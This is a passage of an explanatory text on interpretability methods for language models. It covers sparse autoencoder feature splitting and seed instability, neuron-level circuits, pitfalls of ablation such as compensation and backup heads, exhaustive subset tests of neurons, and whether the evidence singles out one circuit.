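The number of latents in an autoencoder, which a researcher chooses before training, affects what the latents respond to. In one autoencoder for Gemma 2, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L", instead of a single latent for the letter. This is feature splitting, in which a larger autoencoder has several specific latents where a smaller one has a general latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites another example from Anthropic's one-layer model, in which a latent for base64 text split into three in a larger autoencoder. One responded to letters within base64 text, one to digits, and one to stretches that encoded ordinary characters.

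Labels can remain accurate after a latent splits. "Lower-case l" can accurately label one latent, and "starts with L" can accurately describe the two together. But splitting can change whether a claim of exclusivity is true. The claim that no other latent responds to base64 text could be true in the small autoencoder and false in the large one, even though the language model is the same.

If larger autoencoders only divided general latents into specific ones, researchers could treat autoencoders of different sizes as describing the same thing at different levels of detail. To check this, Leask and colleagues asked whether autoencoders find "canonical units", which would be unique, complete (no features missing) and atomic (impossible to break down further). They trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents.

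To test for completeness, they took latents from a larger autoencoder and added them one at a time to a smaller one. Adding a latent should improve the reconstruction if it carries new information, and worsen it if it duplicates something the smaller autoencoder already has, because the same contribution would then count twice. Cosine similarity between decoder directions predicted the result fairly well. Latents with a similarity below 0.7 to every direction in the smaller autoencoder tended to improve the reconstruction, and the others tended to make it worse.

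By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest autoencoder were new. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity to the closest latents in the smallest autoencoder was only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the smallest autoencoder's reconstruction error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 on other inputs. The second-smallest autoencoder's error rose about half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52. A researcher who searched only the smallest autoencoder would have found no "make sure" latent because of the autoencoder's size, not because of anything about GPT-2.

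Besides adding detail, the larger autoencoders had some latents that each resembled several latents in a smaller autoencoder, which suggested that these latents were combinations. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder with six latents could have one for each colour and one for each shape, and would need two of them to describe a blue square. With nine latents, it could have one for each combination and would need only one. By the same arithmetic as for the word "short", if the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular, two separate latents have a total activation of 2, while a single "blue square" latent has an activation of 1.41.

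The label "blue square" would describe such a latent accurately, with high precision and recall, and artificially raising the latent's activation would make the network behave as if it had seen a blue square. Yet the network might have no unit for blue squares, only separate representations of colour and shape that happened to be active together. Tests of a single label cannot distinguish this case from one in which the network does have such a unit. To distinguish them, a researcher would need to know whether later layers ever respond to the combination differently from how they respond to blue things and to squares.

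Leask and colleagues tried to break latents down by training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. The first had 49,152 latents and the second had 2,304 "meta-latents", of which about four were active for each latent. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To check these breakdowns, they gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent's own description out of five. The model chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

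This is fairly good evidence that decoder directions have a structure that the first autoencoder did not show, but weaker evidence that "Einstein" is really made of these parts. The meta-latents accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the decoder directions. Someone also had to choose how many meta-latents the second autoencoder has and how many may be active, so its units depend on the same kinds of decision as those of the first. Grindrod's objection to treating latents as parts of a word's meaning applies here too, since a direction can be rebuilt from pieces that are not its natural components.

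Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size of autoencoder gives a complete list of basic units, and recommend choosing the size to suit the task. They studied only two language models and no very large autoencoders. If they are right, a label such as "Einstein" can still be true or false of a particular latent. But a claim that the network has an Einstein feature would also depend on whether an autoencoder of that size divides the network correctly.

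### Autoencoders that differ only in their starting point

The directions in an autoencoder start out as random numbers, which matter if they affect the latents that training produces. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on a layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both received the same text in the same order and differed only in their random starting numbers, which are set by a "seed".

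Latents have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose first had to match the latents in one autoencoder to those in the other. They used an algorithm that pairs latents one to one and maximizes the average similarity of the pairs. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared. In an autoencoder with about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30 per cent. When they compared nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in a given autoencoder had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

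Many of the latents without counterparts had good explanation scores, though their average was lower than that of the shared latents. One had the explanation "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations" and a detection score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other autoencoder had almost nothing in common with it and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. So a latent's label can pass the standard test even if a second run of the same procedure would not have produced the latent.

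In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and a different seed, to measure how likely each latent was to reappear. For each latent in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other autoencoders, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent. About 52 per cent of the latents were stable and 10 per cent were unstable.

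These shares depended heavily on the kind of autoencoder. JumpReLU autoencoders, which appear in the table, learn a threshold for each latent and set any activation below it to zero.

| Type | Average number of active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty on total activation | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

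Paulo and Belrose had also found that autoencoders with a penalty on total activation agreed more across seeds than TopK ones. But the most stable type in the table rebuilds the activations least accurately, so a researcher cannot choose it on stability alone. Longer training reduced the unstable share in the TopK autoencoders, but it was still about 8 per cent after ten billion tokens.

The unstable latents mattered less to the reconstruction and to the language model. Gerasimov and colleagues set randomly chosen latents to zero, removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones because the unstable ones were active less often. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage. The explanations of unstable latents also tended to describe superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent of the explanations of stable latents.

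Gerasimov and colleagues then asked whether the unstable latents of different autoencoders had anything in common as a group. The directions of a group of latents may lie mostly within a subspace, a lower-dimensional part of the layer's activation space, like a plane in three-dimensional space. They found that although individual unstable latents differed between seeds, the main subspace containing those of one autoencoder also accounted well for those of another.

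This could happen with latents that describe a plane. Latents cannot have negative activations, so at least three directions are needed to reach every point in a plane, and three directions 120 degrees apart are enough. The same three directions rotated by 60 degrees would work equally well. Each direction in the first set has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with its nearest neighbours in the second. The usual test requires 0.7, so none of the three latents would count as having reappeared, although both sets describe the same plane. If the network uses the plane but has no preferred directions within it, the meaning of any one latent would depend on an arbitrary choice of directions.

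To check that this mechanism could produce unstable latents, the researchers generated artificial activations from 100 features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of them in a single plane. Autoencoders with different seeds recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly, but the latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers had given each of those 20 features a definite direction, and the autoencoders still failed to find them individually. An unstable latent therefore does not prove that the network has no separate features in that region.

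The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear than that from the artificial example. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable latents spread over about 60 per cent of the layer's dimensions, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable ones. Two subspaces of that size would overlap a good deal even by chance, and knowing that a latent lies somewhere in more than half of the space reveals little about its meaning. The researchers describe the subspace account as one mechanism that could explain instability, and do not claim that it explains every unstable latent.

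Training an autoencoder many times to find out whether one latent would reappear takes a lot of computing. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict this from a single run. They trained TopK autoencoders with three seeds on Pythia 70M and calculated six statistics for each latent. The most informative was how close its decoder direction was to its ten nearest neighbours in the same autoencoder. Latents in crowded regions reappeared more often, although the researchers had expected isolated latents to be the most stable, since every run should find a feature that has no near alternatives. Given one stable and one unstable latent, closeness to neighbours alone ranked them correctly about 82 per cent of the time, and all six statistics together did so about 87 per cent of the time.

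The latents that counted as stable usually responded to the same tokens in each run. Lim and colleagues compared when matched latents fired and found that the median correlation between their activations was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. This is evidence against the possibility that crowded latents only seem to reappear because they have many similar directions to match. The comparison doesn't cover unstable latents, which had no matches.

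The proportion of stable latents in this study also depended on k, the number of latents allowed to be active. It was 64 per cent when k was 64, 56 per cent when k was 128, and 3 per cent when k was 256. Most latents hardly ever fired when k was 256, but even among those that fired more often, only about 16 per cent were stable. A claim that a latent is stable is therefore incomplete without the value of k.

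Stability is worth checking because it rules out some accidents of training. Gerasimov and colleagues found that few latents were stable in a network with random weights, although the latents' explanations could still score highly. But a stable latent may still misrepresent the network. Whenever one feature implies another, the sparsity penalty favours absorption, whatever the seed. Latents that do not activate on words like "short" could therefore appear in every run. Latents for combinations such as "blue square" could also appear in every run. Agreement between seeds shows that a latent does not depend on one starting point, but it could still depend on the loss, the data or the number of latents, which are the same in every run.

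### Returning to neurons

A network's neurons do not depend on a second training process, so two researchers who study the same network will have the same list. There is also no reconstruction error to leave part of the activations unexplained. Researchers moved to autoencoders largely because so many neurons are polysemantic and because explanations in terms of neurons seemed to need far too many of them.

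Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the second reason was partly an artefact of how earlier studies made the comparison. In a language model, the neurons between the attention layers calculate their activations, which a further set of weights then mixes to produce the layer's output. Earlier studies compared latents with the individual numbers in this output, each of which combines many neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations before the mixing. The network applies a separate nonlinear function to each neuron at that point, which gives some reason to expect features to line up with single neurons.

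They tested this on sentences such as "The parents …", which Llama 3.1 8B should continue with "are" rather than "is". For each type of unit, they used 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences to estimate how much each unit contributed to the choice of verb. They then kept the units with the largest contributions, replaced the others with their average values, and tested the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs. Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of the layer's outputs. With a better method of estimating contributions, around 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, and ablating them almost removed that preference. Circuits made of latents did no better at the same size.

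The result shows that a few neurons can be enough for one task, but not that each of them has only one meaning. Neuron 4e:55 could be part of one small circuit for recognising cars and another for recognising cats. The sentences about verbs would mostly lack the other things that a polysemantic neuron responds to, so the experiment would not reveal them. The input claim about such a neuron might therefore be testable on these sentences without any claim about other units, but the exclusivity claim would probably be false.

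Arora and colleagues also examined individual neurons on a harder task. They asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires it to connect Dallas with Texas and Texas with Austin. Their method picked out 257 neurons. They selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these by hand into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They raised or lowered the activations of each group, and for five of the six, this changed the model's most likely answer in the way the group's name suggested. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still gave a state capital, but for a different state.

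Changing the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group was also enough to make the model name the state instead of its capital in most of 50 questions of this kind. This strongly supports a use claim about that neuron, because the prediction was specific and the change worked on many different questions. It does not show that the neuron always has this role, since all 50 questions were about state capitals.

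Some of the other names depended more on the group. An automatic method had described each neuron separately. Of the two neurons grouped under "Dallas", one had a description that mentioned mainly Houston, and the other responded to various places in Texas. A neuron in the "say Austin" group was described as "words ending in 'un'". The names "Dallas" and "say Austin" make sense only given an account of how the model answers the question, so they are claims about the neurons' roles in that circuit. Changing all of a group's activations at once supports the claim about the group, but a member could be contributing nothing.

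Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that they need better ways to group neurons. Grouping would bring back some of the problems of autoencoders, because someone has to decide which neurons belong together, and a different decision could give groups with different meanings. Using neurons removes the dependence on a dictionary of latents, but the more an explanation relies on groups, the more it depends on how the researcher formed them.

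Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis that evidence can count against, and testing it by looking at the next level up or down. After finding a neuron that tracks plurals, a researcher could exclude it and check whether the rest of the layer still carries the information. Neuroscientists studying the prefrontal cortex could still read task information from a population of neurons after excluding those that seemed to specialise in it. After finding a structure that involves many units, a researcher could check whether a few of them would be enough.

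These tests make the choice of unit less arbitrary, but they do not identify one correct unit for every purpose. Hu and colleagues cite unstable latents that lie in reproducible subspaces, where an explanation could hold for the group but not for its members. For example, the claim that a region of activation space concerns punctuation could hold for every seed even if claims about the individual latents in that region did not.

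### Changing the network or dividing its weights

Researchers can also train a language model to be easier to describe. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI did this by training weight-sparse transformers, language models in which most of the weights are zero, which means that most of the possible connections are absent. If a neuron has 5 outgoing connections instead of 5,000, a researcher can check a use claim by looking at 5 other units. The researcher would still have to know what those units do, so the claim would still depend on other claims, but on far fewer of them.

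Such claims, however, are about a specially trained model. Researchers can't make an ordinary model sparse just by deleting most of its weights and expect it to work as before. Even if they find a circuit for plurals in a sparse model, an ordinary model may handle plurals differently, perhaps by relying on superposition. The claim about the sparse model would be easier to test, but applying it to the ordinary model would require assuming that the two work alike, and testing that assumption would mean studying the ordinary model.

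Parameter decomposition keeps the original network and divides up its weights instead of its activations. It aims to write the weights as a sum of simpler components, only a few of which the network needs on any one input. Ideally, each component would do one job, such as matching verbs to plural subjects. This would help with a weakness of autoencoders, which describe a layer's activations but not how the network calculates them. Interpreting a component would also be a claim about use from the start, because a component consists of the weights that do the calculation.

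However, the components have to add up to the original weights, so if one changes, at least one other must change to make up the difference. Different sets of components can also have the same sum, since a weight of 5 could be split into 2 and 3, or 1 and 4. Choosing between them requires another criterion, usually a preference for explaining each input with few, simple components. A similar preference leads autoencoders to merge "short" with "starts with S". To find out whether it causes the same problem here, researchers would have to test networks whose real components are known, as Chanin and colleagues did for latents.

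## Why can removing one component at a time mislead?

The result of ablating any unit depends partly on how its effect combines with the effects of the units that remain. A researcher may therefore be wrong to conclude that a unit plays no part in a task because removing it changes nothing, or that it performs the task because removing it spoils the output.

### OR and AND

Suppose two components, A and B, are active when a model reads "The keys", and a third component uses them to choose "are". In an OR circuit, the model chooses "are" if at least one of A and B is active. In an AND circuit, it does so only if both are. A researcher can remove activations from this normal run, or can start from a corrupted run on "The key", in which A and B are inactive, and restore their activations by copying them from the normal run. Heimersheim and Nanda use circuits like these to show that the two procedures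 find different components:

| Experiment | OR circuit | AND circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal run | are | are |
| Remove A or B alone | are | is |
| Remove both | is | is |
| Corrupted run | is | is |
| Restore A or B alone | are | is |
| Restore both | are | are |

Removing one component at a time finds both parts of the AND circuit and misses both parts of the OR circuit. Restoring one at a time does the reverse. Removal tests whether an activation is necessary while everything else is intact, and restoration tests whether it is sufficient while everything else is corrupted. A researcher who does both can tell these two circuits apart without changing two components at once.

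Restoring one activation at a time can also miss a component that matters. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Restoring the neuron is enough to recover "Prize", because its activation already reflects what the head did. Restoring only the head is not enough, because the word "Peace" is still missing. A researcher using this method would therefore find the neuron and overlook the head.

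An average over many different removals might seem fairer than either test. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a payoff among the players of a game, is such an average. The researcher removes the components one after another, in every possible order, and averages the loss that each one causes when its turn comes. Counting "are" as 1 and "is" as 0, the losses are:

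| Order of removal | OR: A | OR: B | AND: A | AND: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B, then A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The Shapley value divides the credit among components so that the shares add up to the whole. But A and B each get one half whether they can replace each other, need each other or independently add 0.5 to the output, so the shares don't distinguish between these cases.

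The interaction between A and B does show this. It is the loss from removing both minus the losses from removing each alone. For the OR circuit it is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, for the AND circuit 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and for simple addition 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. With two components, the Shapley value is a component's own loss plus half the interaction, so OR (0 + 0.5) and AND (1 − 0.5) have the same Shapley value despite their opposite interactions. To measure the interaction, the researcher has to remove A and B together at least once.

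### Compensation in language models

Wang and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in GPT-2 small. They ablated all three name mover heads at once to check that they had not missed any, and the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names fell by only 5 per cent. They then searched for heads that had begun to affect the output directly, and called the eight strongest "backup name movers". Before the ablation, only four of these had closely resembled name movers. Two had copied both names equally, and the other two had mostly copied the wrong one. Even removing the whole group was misleading, because the heads that could replace it were outside the group.

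Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that disables random parts of a network and so encourages it to develop backup components. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts and measured the effect of each attention layer in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the predicted token. The total effect is how much that score falls when researchers ablate the layer and let the rest of the network respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablating a layer also deprives later layers of information.

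The rest of the network compensated in two ways. A later attention layer contributed more than before, and some later layers of neurons, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. The compensation was also quite regular, and at layer 23 of 32, a straight line relating it to the direct effect explained 92 per cent of the variance.

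Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text and found that self-repair was less regular. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair occurred in models of several sizes and families, but for a given head it varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so ablating a useful head improved the prediction.

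Part of this compensation came from rescaling, not from another component taking over. Before a language model calculates its scores, it divides its final activations by a number S that grows with their overall size. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so S falls and the remaining contributions to the scores grow. Suppose the right token has a score of 20, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head lowers S by 2 per cent. The remaining 19.5 becomes about 19.9, so the head appears to contribute only 0.1. Rushing and Nanda estimated, very roughly, that this rescaling offsets 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. A researcher can prevent it by holding S at its original value.

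More recent measurements confirm the basic finding. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retested the name movers on sentences where the intact model had a gap of 2.57 between the two names. Removing the three name movers reduced the gap by 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backups had 1.9 times the summed effect of removing each head alone. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL and measured 0.97 points of repair, of which 0.51 came from larger contributions by the remaining components. It also found compensation when every head stayed in place and only the precision of the model's stored weights was reduced. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar effect in an image model and shows that it depends on what the removed block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

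### Do backups switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most "backup" components are active all along and work against the component that the researcher removes, rather than sitting idle until it fails. Suppose one neuron adds 1.0 to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first neuron also removes the reason for the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3, even though nothing has switched on. A single ablation cannot distinguish this from a real backup, because it shows how the later neuron behaves at only one level of damage to the earlier one.

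Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the damage in steps. They had four models judge whether statements were true, and in each model they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the verdict. They gradually moved these neurons' activations from their values on a true statement to those on a matching false one, and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the verdict at each step. For 68 units, the contribution followed a sloping straight line, and 52 of these units opposed the main neurons. Lines fitted to three steps also predicted steps in between fairly well. In GPT-2 small, on the task with the two names, seven of the ten heads that the ablation could affect also followed a sloping straight line, and all seven were opponents.

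A unit that switched on only after serious damage would have bent the line, so the lack of a bend is good evidence that many of the units don't work that way. It doesn't show how common such opponents are, because Ahmad and colleagues had picked units that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. Compensation may also have more than one source. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that when the name movers are removed, backup heads attend more, while the heads that normally lower a name's score attend less.

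If Ahmad and colleagues are right, compensation is easier to test than it seemed when researchers used it only to explain away a failed ablation. A researcher can make a specific use claim about two units, such as that one neuron opposes another with a given strength. This claim predicts what will happen at every level of damage, and the researcher can check it without knowing what the other units do. But the test requires changing both units in the same run.

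Compensation does little harm for some purposes. Rushing and Nanda point out that finding a circuit only requires knowing which components matter, and that a few usually matter far more than the rest. A head that adds 1.0 to a score will still stand out if the network makes up for 70 per cent of the effect of removing it. Compensation is more of a problem for components near the threshold for inclusion, for claims about how much a component contributes, and above all for the claim that no other component does the same thing.

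Neuroscientists have met the same difficulty. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on a brain area that mice use to prepare a movement. When researchers briefly silenced the area on one side of the brain, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Silencing only one side could not have shown that each side can restore the other.

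### What to put in place of an activation

The result of an ablation can depend on whether the researcher replaces the activation with zero, with an average or with its value on another input (resampling). *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) argues that resampling is better because zeros and averages can push a network into states that no real input would produce. In Rushing and Nanda's tests, replacing activations with zero distorted the final rescaling most, and for one head in a small model it often raised the right token's score even though the head had been helping.

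Ahmad and colleagues put all three replacements on one scale. Let a be a neuron's activation on a true statement, a′ its activation on the matching false one, and m the midpoint between them. Replacing a with a value v amounts to a dose of

λ = (v − m)/(a − m).

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. Suppose a is 6 and a′ is 2, so m is 4. Replacing the activation with a data-set average of 5 gives a dose of 0.5, which removes only half of the signal. Replacing it with zero gives a dose of −2, which signals "false" more strongly than the false statement does. Resampling from the false statement gives −1, but resampling from another true statement might give about 1, which changes almost nothing. Researchers using different replacement methods could therefore correctly report different effects for the same neuron.

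The scale also shows when zero is a particularly bad choice. If a neuron's activation is 2.53 on one input and 2.41 on the other, setting it to zero is a dose of about −41. The output may well change, even though the neuron hardly distinguishes between the two inputs.

### All 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports a very similar case. It goes further than most work on interactions because Yavuz kept the groups small enough to test every combination. Twelve neurons have 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, including the empty one.

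The first study tested Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on ten two-option questions about capital cities, with options such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured the margin, the score of the right letter minus the score of the wrong one. For each question, he chose 12 neurons from two layers, mostly by how much the margin fell when he set each to zero, and then tested every subset of those 12.

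The groups did very well by the usual standards. Zeroing all 12 neurons lowered the margin by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. The sum of the neurons' individual effects predicted the effects of zeroing subsets almost perfectly (R² = 0.99), and no pair of neurons interacted noticeably. The pattern held when Yavuz rephrased the questions, and zeroing the group still lowered the margin by 24 per cent on ten new questions.

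Then he resampled the neurons' activations, replacing them with their values from other capital questions. The margin did not change, even when the other question had a different correct letter. The activations were nearly the same on every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical variation of 0.12. The model evidently relied on this constant signal, so the claim that the neurons matter was true. But a researcher who had called them "capital city neurons", or said that they helped the model to recall Paris, could have cited a large effect, a random control and a successful test on new questions, none of which was evidence for that claim. Resampling exposed this problem, but testing the neurons jointly did not, because their effects added up.

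For the second study, Yavuz needed questions whose answers would change if the neurons' content changed. He took the idea from Goodfire, an interpretability company, which had removed 18 neurons from a much larger Qwen model and changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to get from the film to Simba and then to Scar. For each question, he patched in the activations that 12 neurons (not the ones Goodfire removed) had when the model was asked only the first step, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?"

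He did this in three models with between one and two billion parameters, using only questions that the model could answer. An answer counts as flipped if the model comes to score the intermediate answer (Simba) above the right one (Scar):

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Questions flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
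| Neurons in the smallest flipping subset | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Flipped questions with disjoint flipping subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Pairs with a noticeable interaction | 4 of 726 | 7 of 726 | 11 of 660 |

The full group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. In 17 of the 28 flipped questions, the group contained at least two subsets with no neuron in common, each of which could flip the answer alone. "These 12 neurons change the answer" would be true in all these cases, but "the model needs these 12 neurons to give this answer" would not follow. (Whether different whole circuits can explain the same behaviour equally well is a larger question.)

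Many disjoint subsets can each flip the answer even when few pairs of neurons interact. In an OR circuit, disjoint subsets and interactions always occur together, but a flip can also result from plain addition. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 3, any four neurons will flip the answer, so the group contains three disjoint subsets. If the margin is 7, a flip takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must share at least four, so no two are disjoint. Only the model's confidence differs between the two cases. Yavuz's results fit this explanation. Disjoint subsets existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4, and for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin, though he chose the cut-off after looking at some of the data.

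This supports testing neurons one at a time, provided the researcher measures the margin and not just the answer. The 12 single effects predicted the effects of the 4,096 subsets quite well, with an R² between 0.84 and 0.90. On average, a subset's effect was about a fifth smaller than the sum of its neurons' single effects, so the effects must have overlapped somewhat, but the overlap was spread in small amounts across many neurons.

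Yavuz points out most of the limitations himself. He chose neurons that had large effects alone or that a similar estimate ranked highly, which could exclude a neuron that matters only when others are missing, such as a dormant backup. The calculations in the second study were also imprecise enough to hide small interactions. The patching was less specific than the change from Scar to Simba suggests. Activations from an unrelated two-step question also lowered the margin by 85 to 92 per cent, so part of the effect came from disrupting the right answer rather than supplying the intermediate one.

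### Which joint tests help, and what they cost

The right joint test depends on how a one-at-a-time result could be wrong. If a group of components might only be supplying a constant signal, we can resample the whole group, which takes one extra run per question. If a component might seem unimportant because another does the same work in parallel, we can restore each component separately in a corrupted run, which takes one run per component.

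Restoration does not reveal a backup that is completely dormant. Suppose B becomes active only when A is missing. B is zero in the normal run, so neither removing it nor copying its value into a corrupted run changes anything. Gong and colleagues prove that such a component can be indistinguishable from a useless one under any score based only on its own activation, its own ablation and the output's sensitivity to it in the intact model. They instead ablate every candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen group, and look for candidates whose effect is larger the second time. The increase reflects all interactions between the candidate and the group, including those that involve several group members at once.

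They tried this on GPT-2 small by removing the three name movers. Given one of the eight known backups and one other head, the method ranked the backup higher 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. But when they removed other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the method did no better than chance. The claim about the backups therefore depends on the claim about the name movers, because the researcher must identify the name movers correctly before the method can find their backups.

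The cost of a joint test depends mainly on how many combinations it covers. These are the numbers of ablated runs needed for each input:

| Test | Runs for n components | 12 neurons | 144 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each alone | n | 12 | 144 |
| Remove a group of three, then each of the others as well | n − 2 | 10 | 142 |
| Remove every pair | n(n − 1)/2 | 66 | 10,296 |
| Remove every subset | 2ⁿ | 4,096 | about 2 × 10⁴³ |

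Researchers could feasibly test removing every pair of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, but they would miss a function that any one of three heads could perform, because removing two would still leave the third. Calculating an exact Shapley value requires results for every subset of heads, although researchers can estimate it from a random sample of orders in which to remove the heads.

Testing every subset is impractical even for the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, which have about 67 million subsets. They tested whether the circuit was complete, meaning that it still matches the model after the same heads are removed from both. If a model has two parallel mechanisms and the circuit includes only one, removing that one disables the circuit, but the model can still use the other. When they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, the circuit and the model still matched closely.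 They then built subsets one head at a time, always adding the head that increased the mismatch most, and found mismatches of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original gap between the two names. These subsets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues usually could not say what the heads in a subset had in common.

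## Does the evidence single out one circuit?

Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with the full GPT-2 small model, but not with rival circuits. A different set of heads might have reproduced the model's outputs equally well. If so, finding one circuit that passes the tests would not show that the model works that way.

In statistics, a model is identifiable if only one set of parameter values fits the data under given assumptions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to interpretability, where an explanation of a network's behaviour is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards. The paper defines an explanation as an algorithm and the place in the network that carries it out. Two explanations of the same behaviour conflict if they differ in either the algorithm or its location. In a small enough network,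 researchers can measure underdetermination by counting the conflicting explanations.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

The paper's main example is XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it. One is to check that at least one input is 1 (OR) and that they are not both 1 (AND). Another is to check separately for each case in which only one input is 1.

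An invented network with two hidden neurons shows how one network can have more than one reading:

| Inputs a and b | h₁ = a + b | h₂ = max(0, a + b − 0.5) | Output = 3h₁ − 4h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of each | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

To read each neuron as a logic gate, a researcher has to decide how active it must be to count as on. If h₁ is on above 0.5 and h₂ is on above 1, then h₁ computes OR, h₂ computes AND, and the output is 1 when h₁ is on and h₂ is off. But if the thresholds are 1.5 and 0.25, then h₁ computes AND, h₂ computes OR, and the output is 1 when h₂ is on and h₁ is off. Both readings are correct for every input, although they give the two neurons opposite roles.

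Activation patching can separate these two readings. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 0 and 0 but sets h₁ to 1, its activation when one input is 1. The output rises to 3, which counts as on. The first reading predicts this, because OR is now on and AND is off. The second predicts that the output will stay off, because under that reading the threshold for h₁ is above 1. So the second reading is wrong about what the neurons do, even though it fits all the ordinary runs.

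Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Researchers match each intermediate step of the algorithm to part of the network. They then replace the value of a step with its value on another input, make the matching replacement in the network, and check whether the algorithm and the network give the same output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of replacements for which the outputs match.

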